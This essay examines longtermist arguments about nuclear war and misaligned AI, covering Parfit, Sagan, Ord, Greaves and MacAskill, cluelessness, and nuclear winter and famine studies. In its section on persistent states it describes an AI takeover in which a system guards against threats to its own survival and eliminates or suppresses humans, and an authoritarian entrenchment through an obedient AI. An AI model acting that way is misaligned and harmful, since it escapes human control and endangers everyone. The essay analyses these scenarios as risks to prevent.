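# Existential risks from AI misalignment and nuclear war as reasons for present action on the far future

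## Why do nuclear war and AI raise a question about people who do not yet exist?

Nuclear war and misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) are the two most discussed ways that people alive now might end or permanently ruin the human future. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Either threat could kill or harm a great many living people, and many people think that is reason enough to reduce it. Since the early 1980s, though, some philosophers and scientists have argued that most of the loss would be the lives that would otherwise follow over thousands or millions of years. If they are right, both threats deserve far more effort than the deaths of living people alone would justify, and which one deserves priority may also change.

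The best-known statement of the argument takes up about a page. At the very end of a long book on reasons and personal identity, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people in the world.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Nobody disputes that a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people is worse than peace, or that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the first, and the death counts support that answer. Of the roughly 4.8 billion people alive in 1984, the first war would kill about 4.75 billion, and the second would kill fewer than 50 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the second difference was "very much greater".

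Parfit's reason was the length of the possible future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Nearly all of that possible history can still happen if 1 percent of humanity survives and its descendants rebuild, but none of it can if nobody survives. Parfit compared this history to a single day, in which everything up to now would fill a fraction of a second. Ten thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to about 0.9 seconds of a day.

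The comparison assumes, though he did not say so, that the survivors would recover. Without this assumption, the gap between killing 99 percent of people and killing everyone shrinks, possibly to very little. So the argument gives a reason to fear a war from which humanity never recovers, but it leaves open whether any real nuclear war would be like that.

Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. The first is classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, which extinction would cut enormously. Philosophers now usually discuss this position as the total view, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, whoever has it. A good life three million years from now therefore adds as much as a good life today. The second group cares little about sums and values what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick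 called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements of these kinds are probably still to come. Parfit's own example was moral philosophy done without religion. He wrote that it had more room to grow than anything else because many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960.

Parfit was not convinced of the total view himself. Earlier in the book he had followed an argument to the conclusion that the best outcome is an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and in his last chapter he admitted that he had not found a theory of our duties to future people that avoided it and also solved his other puzzles. He seems to have been surer of his verdict on the three outcomes than of any theory that would explain it.

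### From the hydrogen bomb to nuclear winter

The fear that a nuclear war could end the species is a generation older than Parfit's argument. In July 1955, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), which nine others also signed, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The signatories thought radioactive dust could do this, and the American test at Bikini had spread such dust much further than anyone expected. They also drew a distinction close to Parfit's, between universal death and the deaths of everyone in London, New York and Moscow, from which they thought the world might recover within a few centuries.

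Russell and Einstein appealed to the interests of living people when they argued against war. They complained that "mankind" sounded vague and abstract, and that people scarcely grasped that the danger was to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. They expressed hope for continual progress in happiness and knowledge, but did not count the people who might enjoy it. Their case for renouncing war would hold even for a reader who did not care about the far future.

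In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American writer Jonathan Schell (1982) imagined two catastrophes to separate the deaths of living people from the loss of future generations. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive on a habitable planet and perhaps one day repopulate it. In the second, some substance sterilizes every human being and does no other harm. Nobody dies early in the second case, but the population shrinks until no one is left. Apart from the grief and loneliness of the last people, which Schell sets aside, whatever is bad about this outcome must come from the absence of later generations. He called this loss the "second death" and saw that it raises a puzzle. If preventing all future people from existing is a crime, it is hard to say who the victims are, because those people never exist.

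Schell also argued that the stake in extinction is infinite and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity, so people should treat the mere possibility of extinction as morally equal to its certainty. But then nobody can use expected value to decide which extinction risk to deal with first. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of paying £1,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £10. If the loss from extinction is infinite, however, a 1 in 10 chance of it and a 1 in a million chance have the same infinite expected loss.

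A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, put a finite number on the same loss. He was reporting his research with four colleagues on nuclear winter, the global cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight. (Climate scientists still dispute how severe it would be.) A panel of biologists assessed the findings and concluded that they could not rule out human extinction. Some people replied that this changed little, because killing everyone would raise the toll from several hundred million deaths by only a factor of ten or so.

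Sagan answered with a calculation. He assumed a constant population of about five billion, lifespans of about 100 years, and a future of roughly ten million years, which is typical for a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes and some 500 trillion people yet to come. By this measure, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions. The number depends almost entirely on how long humanity is assumed to last. It would be a hundred times larger with Parfit's billion years, and tiny by comparison if some other disaster were due in a few centuries. Sagan offered it as one measure among several. He also mentioned the loss of culture and science, and of the significance of our ancestors' lives, since they had contributed to a future that would no longer arrive.

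His magazine article on nuclear winter reached 10 million American readers, according to *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later credited the scenario with helping to move Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev towards arms reductions. The calculation about 500 trillion people probably had little to do with that, since a leader who learned that the cold would reach his own country within weeks of a first strike already had enough reason to hesitate.

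### From nuclear weapons to AI

None of these writers was concerned with AI. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to extend the argument about nuclear war to any event that could close off the future. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he considered how many people could live if humanity settled other parts of the universe. He concluded that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than about speed, because every delay in settlement would prevent a great many potential lives, but never settling would prevent all of them.

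Ten years later, Bostrom (2013) extended the claim beyond utilitarianism. He argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. He proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

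An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. Extinction is the obvious case. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) lists two others: a collapse of civilization from which there is no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt. The second of Parfit's three outcomes, though horrific, is therefore probably not an existential catastrophe. A misaligned AI might take permanent control of the world, which could be an existential catastrophe even if no one died. Parfit's outcomes, which range from peace to 100 percent killed, do not include this case.

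Ord had studied under Parfit. According to The New York Review of Books, he admits in the book that as a younger man he sometimes took comfort in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all, since people who never exist cannot suffer. By 2020 he regarded protecting humanity's future as possibly our most important duty.

Ord's book opens with a story about one man who may have prevented a nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped warning charges around the Soviet submarine B-59. The crew had been out of radio contact and did not know whether war had started. The captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On any of the other three submarines, their agreement would have been enough to fire. But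 B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, and he refused. Ord grants that the captain might not have fired anyway, but he thinks a nuclear strike on the American ships would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war.

It does not follow that the war would have ended the human future, and Ord kept the two questions apart when he came to put numbers on the risks. He estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about 1 in 6, the odds of Russian roulette, as the reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarked. His two estimates for the threats at issue here were:

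- misaligned AI: about 1 in 10;
- nuclear war: about 1 in 1,000.

The later debate starts from this hundredfold difference, which is easy to misread. The nuclear figure is the chance that a war happens and humanity never recovers, so a person could accept it and still think nuclear war quite likely this century. Both figures are one careful person's judgement, and there is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Such estimates vary a lot. In 1980 Sagan put the chance of extinction within a century at 60 percent, which the same reviewer thought far too gloomy. The AI figure is less reliable than the nuclear one, since in 2020 Ord was judging machines that nobody had yet built, and the evidence about AI has changed a good deal since then.

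### Whether people can, and why they should

Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill had coined the word "longtermism" around 2017 for the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The far future here means everything more than about a hundred years after a decision. Strong longtermism holds that far-future effects matter most in today's most important decisions. Someone can hold the weaker view and still think that a government should spend most of its money on people who are alive now.

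Either version depends on the factual question of whether people today can affect the existence and well-being of people in the far future. Most of what anyone does seems to leave no trace after a few centuries. Extinction is the clearest exception because it cannot be undone, and this is the main reason nuclear war and AI come up so often in this debate. But preventing a war in 2030 does little for the people of the year 100,000 if something else destroys humanity in 2130.

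The other, moral question is why people should try to have such effects, supposing they can. This is Schell's puzzle about the crime without victims, and the total view is only one possible answer to it. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed with Ord that the far future should not count for less just because it is far away. He still found the case incomplete because it lacked an explanation of why the disappearance of humanity should matter to people living now. He also worried that if potential people millions of years away count in full, we risk becoming "moral slaves" to them, and may worry less about climate change, which is already doing harm, than about a rogue AI that may never exist.

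The moral question of whether it is bad if future people never exist is independent of the factual question of whether present actions can affect the far future. A person can be sure that a nuclear war would prevent trillions of lives and see nothing bad in their absence, or can care deeply about those lives and doubt that anything done today will make a difference to them. The moral answer also changes how the two threats compare. If only the people alive now count, a war that kills 99 percent of them is almost as bad as extinction, and the prospects of the survivors' descendants matter little. On the total view, those prospects account for nearly all of what is at stake, so a permanent AI takeover that killed no one could be far worse than the war.

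## Can anything done today still matter in thousands of years?

A new hospital treats patients for perhaps sixty years before it is demolished. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, call the idea that effects generally fade like this the washing-out hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, the expected differences in value between our options shrink so fast over time that near-future effects usually decide which option is best. If that were true of every decision, strong longtermism would be false, no matter how many people might live later.

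A lot depends on how fast the differences shrink. Suppose a project does 1 unit of good in its first year and 10 percent less in each year after that. The total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10 even if the series never stops. Everything after the first hundred years adds only about 0.0003. A project that does 1 unit of good every year for 10,000 years is worth 10,000, and 9,900 of those units arrive after the first century. Slower rates of fading fall in between:

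| What happens to a benefit of 1 a year | Total benefit | Share that arrives after year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It shrinks by 10% a year | 10 | 0.003% |
| It shrinks by 1% a year | 100 | 37% |
| It shrinks by 0.1% a year | 1,000 | 90% |
| It stays constant for 10,000 years, then stops | 10,000 | 99% |

An effect doesn't have to be permanent to matter mostly in the far future. One that shrinks by 0.1% a year halves about every 700 years, so most of its value still lies more than a century away. The stakes may also grow over time if later populations are larger. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney therefore asks whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to influence it predictably shrinks.

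### States that last

Greaves and MacAskill accept that effects wash out in some decisions. Their answer is to describe a kind of situation in which they would not. Imagine every condition the world could be in at a single moment, and think of history as a path through these conditions. A persistent state is a set of conditions in which the world, once it enters, can be expected to stay for an extremely long time. People can have a lasting expected effect on the future if four things are true:

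1. There are at least two persistent states.
2. One of them is much better than another.
3. The world has not yet entered any of them, but might settle into one in the foreseeable future.
4. Something people can do now changes the odds of which one it enters.

The effect then lasts as long as the state does, without anyone having to maintain it. Even a small change in the odds can be worth a lot. Suppose two states would each last 10,000 years, one worth 1 unit a year and the other worth nothing. An action that raises the probability of the better one by 1 in 1,000 has an expected value of 10 units, equal to the total value of the fading project above.

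Extinction is a persistent state, and Greaves and MacAskill count the continued existence of humanity as another. This second state doesn't fit their third condition well, because the world is already in it. Extinction is also permanent, whereas humanity continues to exist only if it survives every later danger. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 percent a century, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century applied to every century after it, the average would be about 600 years. Preventing extinction today can therefore matter for thousands of years, but only if later risks are much lower than Ord thinks the present one is.

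A nuclear war that left survivors could still have lasting effects, because the population might not grow back. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question whether it would recover in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). They use three standard models of how fertility responds to economic conditions, and summarize the results in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). If a catastrophe kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, as a pandemic would, only the Malthusian model clearly predicts a recovery. If it destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three models does. The economy is then smaller but has the same proportions, so in these models the survivors have no reason to have more children than before.

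A population that is 10 percent smaller and never catches up loses 10 percent of all future lives. For each person killed, that is as great a loss of future lives as extinction. A real nuclear war would probably fall between the two cases, since it would burn cities but leave much of the land. The models describe ordinary economic life, and nobody knows how well they would apply to the survivors of such a war. Still, they show that Parfit's assumption of recovery needs an argument.

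Greaves and MacAskill's other example is permanent control of the world by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. They describe two ways this could happen. In an AI takeover, a system with its own goals gathers resources, guards against threats to its survival, and eliminates or permanently suppresses humans because they might interfere. In what they call an entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian government gets the technology first and uses it to dominate the world. Its leader then hands power to an AI built to share his goals.

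Human regimes tend to end because rulers die, successors disagree, soldiers change sides or subjects revolt. An AI ruler would not age, could copy itself, could watch every part of society, and could use machines as its police and army. This example meets all four conditions more clearly than extinction does, because the world has not yet entered any state of this kind. But it depends on a prediction about how stable such a government would be, and there is no precedent for one.

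In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people could use AI to fix today's values in place permanently. A system too rigid to change might fail when it met an unforeseen problem, and creative descendants would be hard to bind for ever. His main target is the claim that anyone can knowingly improve the world of a billion years from now. For a donation today to do so, an unbroken chain of events must connect it to the distant benefit. If the chain has a 50 percent chance of breaking in each century, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 1,000, and its chance of lasting a billion years is less than 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Schwitzgebel then makes much more favourable assumptions, in which humanity survives the next 10,000 years and almost eliminates the danger, so that the chain has only a 1 percent chance of breaking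 in each million years. Even then, its chance of lasting a billion years is about 0.004 percent.

This argument is strong against relying on Parfit's billion years, but much weaker against caring about the next few thousand. Schwitzgebel thinks that the effects of a nuclear war over a thousand years would plausibly be bad overall, and that AI risk is worth taking seriously on a timescale of centuries. He also grants that if someone could obliterate the Earth, it would be reasonable to expect the future to be much worse a billion years later as a result. It is easier to be confident that the harm from a catastrophe would last than that the benefits of preventing one would.

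### Which people exist, and how well they live

Extinction determines whether anyone exists in the far future. Permanent control by an AI might instead leave a large population, of humans or of AI systems whose interests matter morally, and would then determine how well they live. Present actions also affect which people exist, and this effect is by far the most common. A driver who holds up traffic for ten minutes changes when dozens of people get home, and so probably which children some of them conceive. Those children have children, and after enough generations the delay may have changed the identity of everyone alive.

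In one sense, then, effects never wash out, because the actual consequences of the traffic jam may keep growing for as long as there are people. Greaves and MacAskill therefore regard the hypothesis as plainly false when it is about actual differences, and dispute only the version about expected differences. But the driver has no reason to expect that the people who exist because of the jam will be better or worse off than those who would have existed otherwise. (Whether a policy can wrong people who would not have existed without it is a separate puzzle, the non-identity problem.) Although changing who exists is the most reliable long-run effect anyone has, it doesn't help in deciding what to do.

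### Reasons on both sides

The driver's ignorance is an example of what philosophers call simple cluelessness. The jam might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but it might equally prevent one, and there is no evidence for either. Greaves and MacAskill think such possibilities cancel out when we compare the expected values of ordinary acts, so we can decide based on the effects we can foresee. This seems right, since it would be strange to stay at home for fear that driving might lead to a dictatorship centuries later.

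In a paper of 2016, Greaves distinguished this from complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons to expect good long-run effects and real reasons to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them. These reasons don't cancel, because they are of different kinds and nothing guarantees that they are equally strong. Both threats provide examples:

- **Nuclear weapons.** A government cuts its arsenal by half. If a war comes, fewer cities burn, and the survivors have a better chance of recovering. But its rivals may now be less afraid of it, and a war between great powers may become more likely.
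- **AI.** A foundation pays for research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. This should make an AI takeover less likely. But a dictator who wanted to entrench his rule for ever would need exactly this kind of obedient system, and the research might help him to get one.

Someone who hasn't studied these questions could reasonably be unsure whether either policy helps or harms the far future. Schwitzgebel thinks this uncertainty goes much deeper, and he illustrates it by constructing an argument for starting a nuclear war. He supposes that the war has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity, but otherwise frightens the survivors into taking more care, which permanently lowers the risk of extinction from 2 percent per century to 1.9 percent. Under these assumptions, the war raises humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 13.3 percent to 14.0 percent.

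He doesn't believe this. He is arguing that anyone can attach numbers to a story about the distant future, and that we have no good way to tell which stories are sound.

But we can sometimes tell which effects are more likely to last. On Schwitzgebel's numbers, the war's benefit outweighs its harm only if the survivors and their descendants stay frightened for about 5,000 years, as long as recorded history. If the lesson fades after a thousand years and the risk returns to 2 percent, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is 12.7 percent, lower than without the war. Extinction would be permanent, while the caution would have to survive some two hundred generations. So the tendency of effects to wash out counts much more against the war's supposed benefit than against its harm. The arms cut and the safety research are harder to judge because their good and bad effects work through the same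 persistent states.

### How good are the replies?

Greaves and MacAskill think funding AI safety differs from causing a traffic jam because the people who do the work are trying to make AI safer. They argue that it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that these people are no more likely to make AI safer than to make it less safe. This is a fair reply to simple cluelessness, but only the beginning of a reply to complex cluelessness, where the worry is about a specific and foreseeable way of doing harm.

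They also consider the possibility that the most important considerations have not occurred to anyone. They imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. With hindsight, the best thing to do would have been to bring the scientific revolution forward, but this person might well have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. We may be in much the same position. Greaves and MacAskill give three reasons why this need not stop us from using expected value:

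- Everyone reasons with simplified models, and missing a detail is no different in principle from lacking a piece of information.
- We can add a catch-all possibility to the list, "everything I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value like any other.
- The best options may be ones we have missed, but the case for longtermism needs only one option with large expected benefits for the far future, and that could be one we already know.

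The first is right about what it is rational to do with the information one has. The second doesn't say what value to give the catch-all, which is the difficult part. A person who sets it at zero is just assuming that the unknown effects cancel. The third would work if the only danger were missing a better option. But the medieval longtermist also did harm with the option he chose, and an unknown harm can turn an apparent benefit into a loss.

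Another objection is that the probabilities are so arbitrary that the argument only reflects the opinions of the people making it. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this, and they respond by showing how pessimistic someone would have to be to reject their conclusion. Suppose that only 100 trillion future lives are at stake, far below their main estimate, that the chance of a catastrophe from AI is only 0.001 percent, and that a billion dollars of careful spending removes only 0.001 percent of that chance. Every $100 would then save 0.001 lives in expectation, fewer than the roughly 0.025 saved by spending the same money on bednets against malaria. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, and most people who have looked at the evidence on AI would probably agree.

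This calculation estimates the size of the benefit, but it doesn't address the concern about cluelessness, which is whether there is a benefit at all. On the estimates they describe as highly conservative, a billion dollars lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Suppose that the same money might also cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, and that we can only narrow the chance of this to between 0.0005 and 0.0015 percent. With 100 trillion lives at stake, the expected net effect is then anywhere from half a billion lives saved to half a billion lost. A larger future would increase both figures without settling whether the spending does more good than harm.

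Some philosophers think it is a mistake to pick a single probability in a case like this. They represent a person's opinion with a set of probabilities, and call one option better than another only if it is better on every probability in the set. On this view, spending the billion dollars in the example is neither better nor worse than spending it on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set would include a probability on which AI safety work does as little as 0.001 lives' worth of good per $100, but they admit that this is less clear than their conclusion about single probabilities. They also list the treatment of cluelessness among the three weakest points in their case.

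Finally, a donor might dislike bets with unknown odds. Offered one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with red and black in unknown proportions, many people prefer to bet on the first, whichever colour wins. A donor with the same attitude might prefer bednets, whose effects researchers have measured. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an altruist should care how uncertain the world's prospects are, not how uncertain her own contribution is. Suppose she already has a bet that pays $100 if the next ball from the unknown urn is red. If she adds a $100 bet on black for the same draw, she is certain to get $100, even though the second bet has unknown odds when taken alone. Nobody knows how high the risk of extinction is today, so paying to reduce it need not make the world's prospects more uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill also think aversion to unknown odds is irrational, which other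 philosophers dispute. A donor may still want to know that her own money did some good, but that is a different aim from wanting the future to go well.

Cluelessness is a much weaker objection to some projects than to others. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that tracked more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. It is hard to think of a likely way for a better map of asteroids to bring extinction closer. The same is true of a reliable radio link to a submarine like B-59. Measures that prevent accidents are probably less likely to backfire than measures that shift power between states.

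### How far ahead people can see

Past long-range forecasts are little help in deciding how much confidence these judgements deserve. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past attempts to forecast ten years or more ahead and concluded that there was little to learn from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check, and for others the necessary facts were hard to find. The forecasters rarely said how confident they were. There was also usually no simple baseline for comparison, so even a correct forecast might have been an easy one. He therefore found the record to be poor evidence of whether long-range forecasts succeed or fail.

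Other evidence is more discouraging. Schwitzgebel writes that overconfidence is widespread in forecasting, and that even expert political and economic forecasters' accuracy declines towards chance over five to ten years. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work and a 2025 chapter by David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt, *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?* There are hardly any longer-range forecasts to score. In the talk *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney says it is very hard to find accurate predictions about anything non-trivial more than a century ahead.

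The argument from persistent states requires predicting whether a treaty or a research programme will make extinction or an AI takeover less likely over the next few decades. It doesn't require predicting how people will live in the year 12,000, because if humanity dies out this century, there will be no people then. Even a few decades is further ahead than experts can forecast well, and since the catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, they can learn little from its absence about whether the policy worked.

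Even some critics accept that a few decisions pass this test. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the far future should guide many fewer choices than longtermists often suggest, and he doubts that it should settle a choice between two public health programmes. But he grants that a philanthropist free to support any cause today "could do far worse than funding a longtermist cause".

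Another response to poor foresight is to leave more of the decisions to people who will know more. Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research into which interventions work, or investing money until a good opportunity comes up. Such long-term investing has some precedent. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin set aside £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, with the last payments due after 200 years, and by 1990 the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. In the 2025 collection, Amanda Askell and Sven Neth's *Longtermist Myopia* also favours keeping options open, and Philip Kitcher's *Coping with Myopia* proposes successive deliberations, so that later people can revisit the question instead of being bound by one early answer.

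All of these proposals require that later people exist and are free to decide. Extinction would leave no one to inherit the money or continue the deliberation, and a permanent AI takeover would leave people with no power to act on what they had learned. Someone who wants to leave the hard judgements to later generations therefore has a reason to prevent both. This reason holds as long as she expects those generations to use their freedom well on the whole, and waiting won't help her if she is unsure of that.

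## Could a nuclear war end the human future?

The explosions in a large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, but most of humanity would survive them. Soot from burning cities could then block sunlight for years and cause harvests to fail, even in countries that were not attacked. Whether this could end the human future depends on how severe the cold and famine were and what happened to the survivors.

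### From burning cities to famine

Soot in the lower atmosphere does little lasting harm to the climate, because rain washes it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins 10 to 17 kilometres up depending on latitude, has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot can also climb after it is released, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries it higher. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires rising this way in 2017, though those fires put up far less soot than nuclear winter would require.

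In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2019), Joshua Coupe and colleagues assumed that the fires of such a war would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper air. They simulated the effects with a modern climate model that included stratospheric chemistry and the growth of soot particles, and compared the results with a 2007 run of an older, coarser NASA model. In both simulations, summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the northern hemisphere. The newer model removed the soot faster but cooled the surface more in the first few years. The agreement between the models is fairly good evidence of what 150 million tonnes of soot would do, but it isn't evidence that a war would produce that much, because both simulations started from that figure.

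Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) carried the chain through to famine in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*. They took six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, and used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country could produce. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest a war between the United States and Russia. Three of the six cases show the range:

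| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Fall in calories from crops, worldwide | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | about 7% | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | about 90% | 5.3 billion |

For the last column, Xia and colleagues calculated how many calories each country would have once it had eaten its stores, with no international trade in food, and how many people those calories could keep alive. If a country had enough for 40 percent of its people, they counted the other 60 percent as dead. Real governments might do better by trading, slaughtering livestock early or planting hardier crops. They might also do much worse, because the crop models simulate the weather but not shortages of diesel, fertilizer and spare parts.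 The figures are therefore more reliable as estimates of the food shortage than as predictions of how many people would die.

Even the worst case in the best-known famine study does not come close to killing everyone. Of the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion used in the study, more than a billion people would still have food after two years. Some of them would be in Australia and New Zealand, which are far from the likely targets and would still grow enough food to feed themselves. The war in Parfit's comparison, which kills 99 percent of people, is therefore much deadlier than this worst case.

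### How much soot would there be?

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the product of four uncertain quantities: the area that burns, the fuel on each square metre, the share of the fuel that turns into soot, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of sixteen either way.

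In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated these early steps instead of assuming their outcome. They used the smallest of the wars above, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. They modelled the fireball and the spread of the fire, using a suburban part of Atlanta as the city, and then put the resulting smoke into a climate model. The fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, fairly close to the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter.

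Reisner's team also ran the climate model with the older assumption, placing 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the upper air, and got about the same cooling as the earlier studies. So the two sides largely agree about how the climate would respond to that soot, but disagree about how much soot the fires would put there.

Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, who had worked on the earlier studies, objected in a 2019 comment that an American suburb has far less to burn than the centre of a crowded South Asian city, that the simulated fire ran for only 40 minutes, and that the model left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in the rising smoke, which would push the smoke higher. Reisner and colleagues answered with new runs that used much more fuel, and held to their conclusion. In 2020, a separate group at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that with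 little fuel the soot stayed low and soon washed out, but with dense fuel it reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for several years.

These results leave it uncertain whether a small war would cause a global famine. They are weaker evidence about a war between the United States and Russia, which would involve far more weapons, most of them larger. Even if only a tenth of the 150 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, that would be 15 million tonnes, close to a case in which Xia and colleagues found that more than 900 million people would be without food.

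In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent assessment of nuclear war's atmospheric effects other than fallout (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The National Academies responded with *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which considered four scenarios, ranging from a single detonation to large exchanges. It followed each scenario from fuel and fire to the rise and spread of smoke through the atmosphere, and found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage. It mainly recommended that US agencies support projects in which different groups run their models on the same cases to find out why their results differ.

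When the committee presented the report, it also asked researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases and more on the whole "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is good advice for most purposes, but anyone asking whether a war could end humanity still has to study the extremes, because a typical outcome would not end it.

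### How large a war is still possible?

The worst case in the famine study involves 4,400 warheads. At the start of 2025, the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,200, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Roughly 9,600 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. About 3,900 were on missiles or at bomber bases, so a war using 4,400 would have required some from storage. Russia and the United States held almost nine tenths of the total, and China, with around 600, was expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

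New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had restricted the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, counting each bomber as one warhead. Both countries have missiles that can carry more warheads than the treaty allowed, so either can now deploy many more without building new weapons. The war that Coupe and colleagues simulated had become slightly less realistic as arsenals shrank after the Cold War, but it may now become more realistic.

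### The Lancet Commission

The most prominent recent judgement that nuclear war could kill everyone comes from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health. On 11 October 2026 the commission presented a report listing 17 threats, only two of which it gave "extinction potential" between now and 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI. Co-chair Natalia Kanem described the risk of extinction from these two as "non-zero" (quoted in Anderson 2026, *Is The World Ending?*).

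According to Anderson, the Commission relied on expert opinion and on superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its figures came from a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at less than 1 in 1,000. The forecasters could draw on the climate and famine studies, so their estimates are not independent evidence.

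"Non-zero" is also a low standard. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could also kill everyone, because they are so unlikely to do so this century. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger, as Dockrill reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026). "Extinction potential" thus seems to mean that a threat could kill everyone and is likely enough this century to be worth planning for. On that reading, the Commission did not find that a nuclear war would probably cause extinction.

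Some of the evidence concerns how a nuclear war might begin. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes a finding of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one close call every three years. The Commission expects the famine after a nuclear war to reach every region, including those far from the fighting. The Commission's heading of "malicious AI" also includes the loss of control over AI systems that nobody intended to be harmful.

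The Commission measures threats mainly in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Every threat on the list could cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100, about twice the toll of COVID-19. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* gives a figure of about 10.4 billion for malicious AI, while Dockrill gives 23.1 billion for obesity, which makes obesity more than twice as bad by this measure. But the count stops in 2100, so it leaves out everyone who would have lived afterwards, and obesity, unlike extinction, will not prevent those people from existing. They could affect the ranking only through the separate label for extinction.

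### Extinction, collapse and recovery

A nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe by causing extinction or by leaving survivors whose descendants never rebuild.

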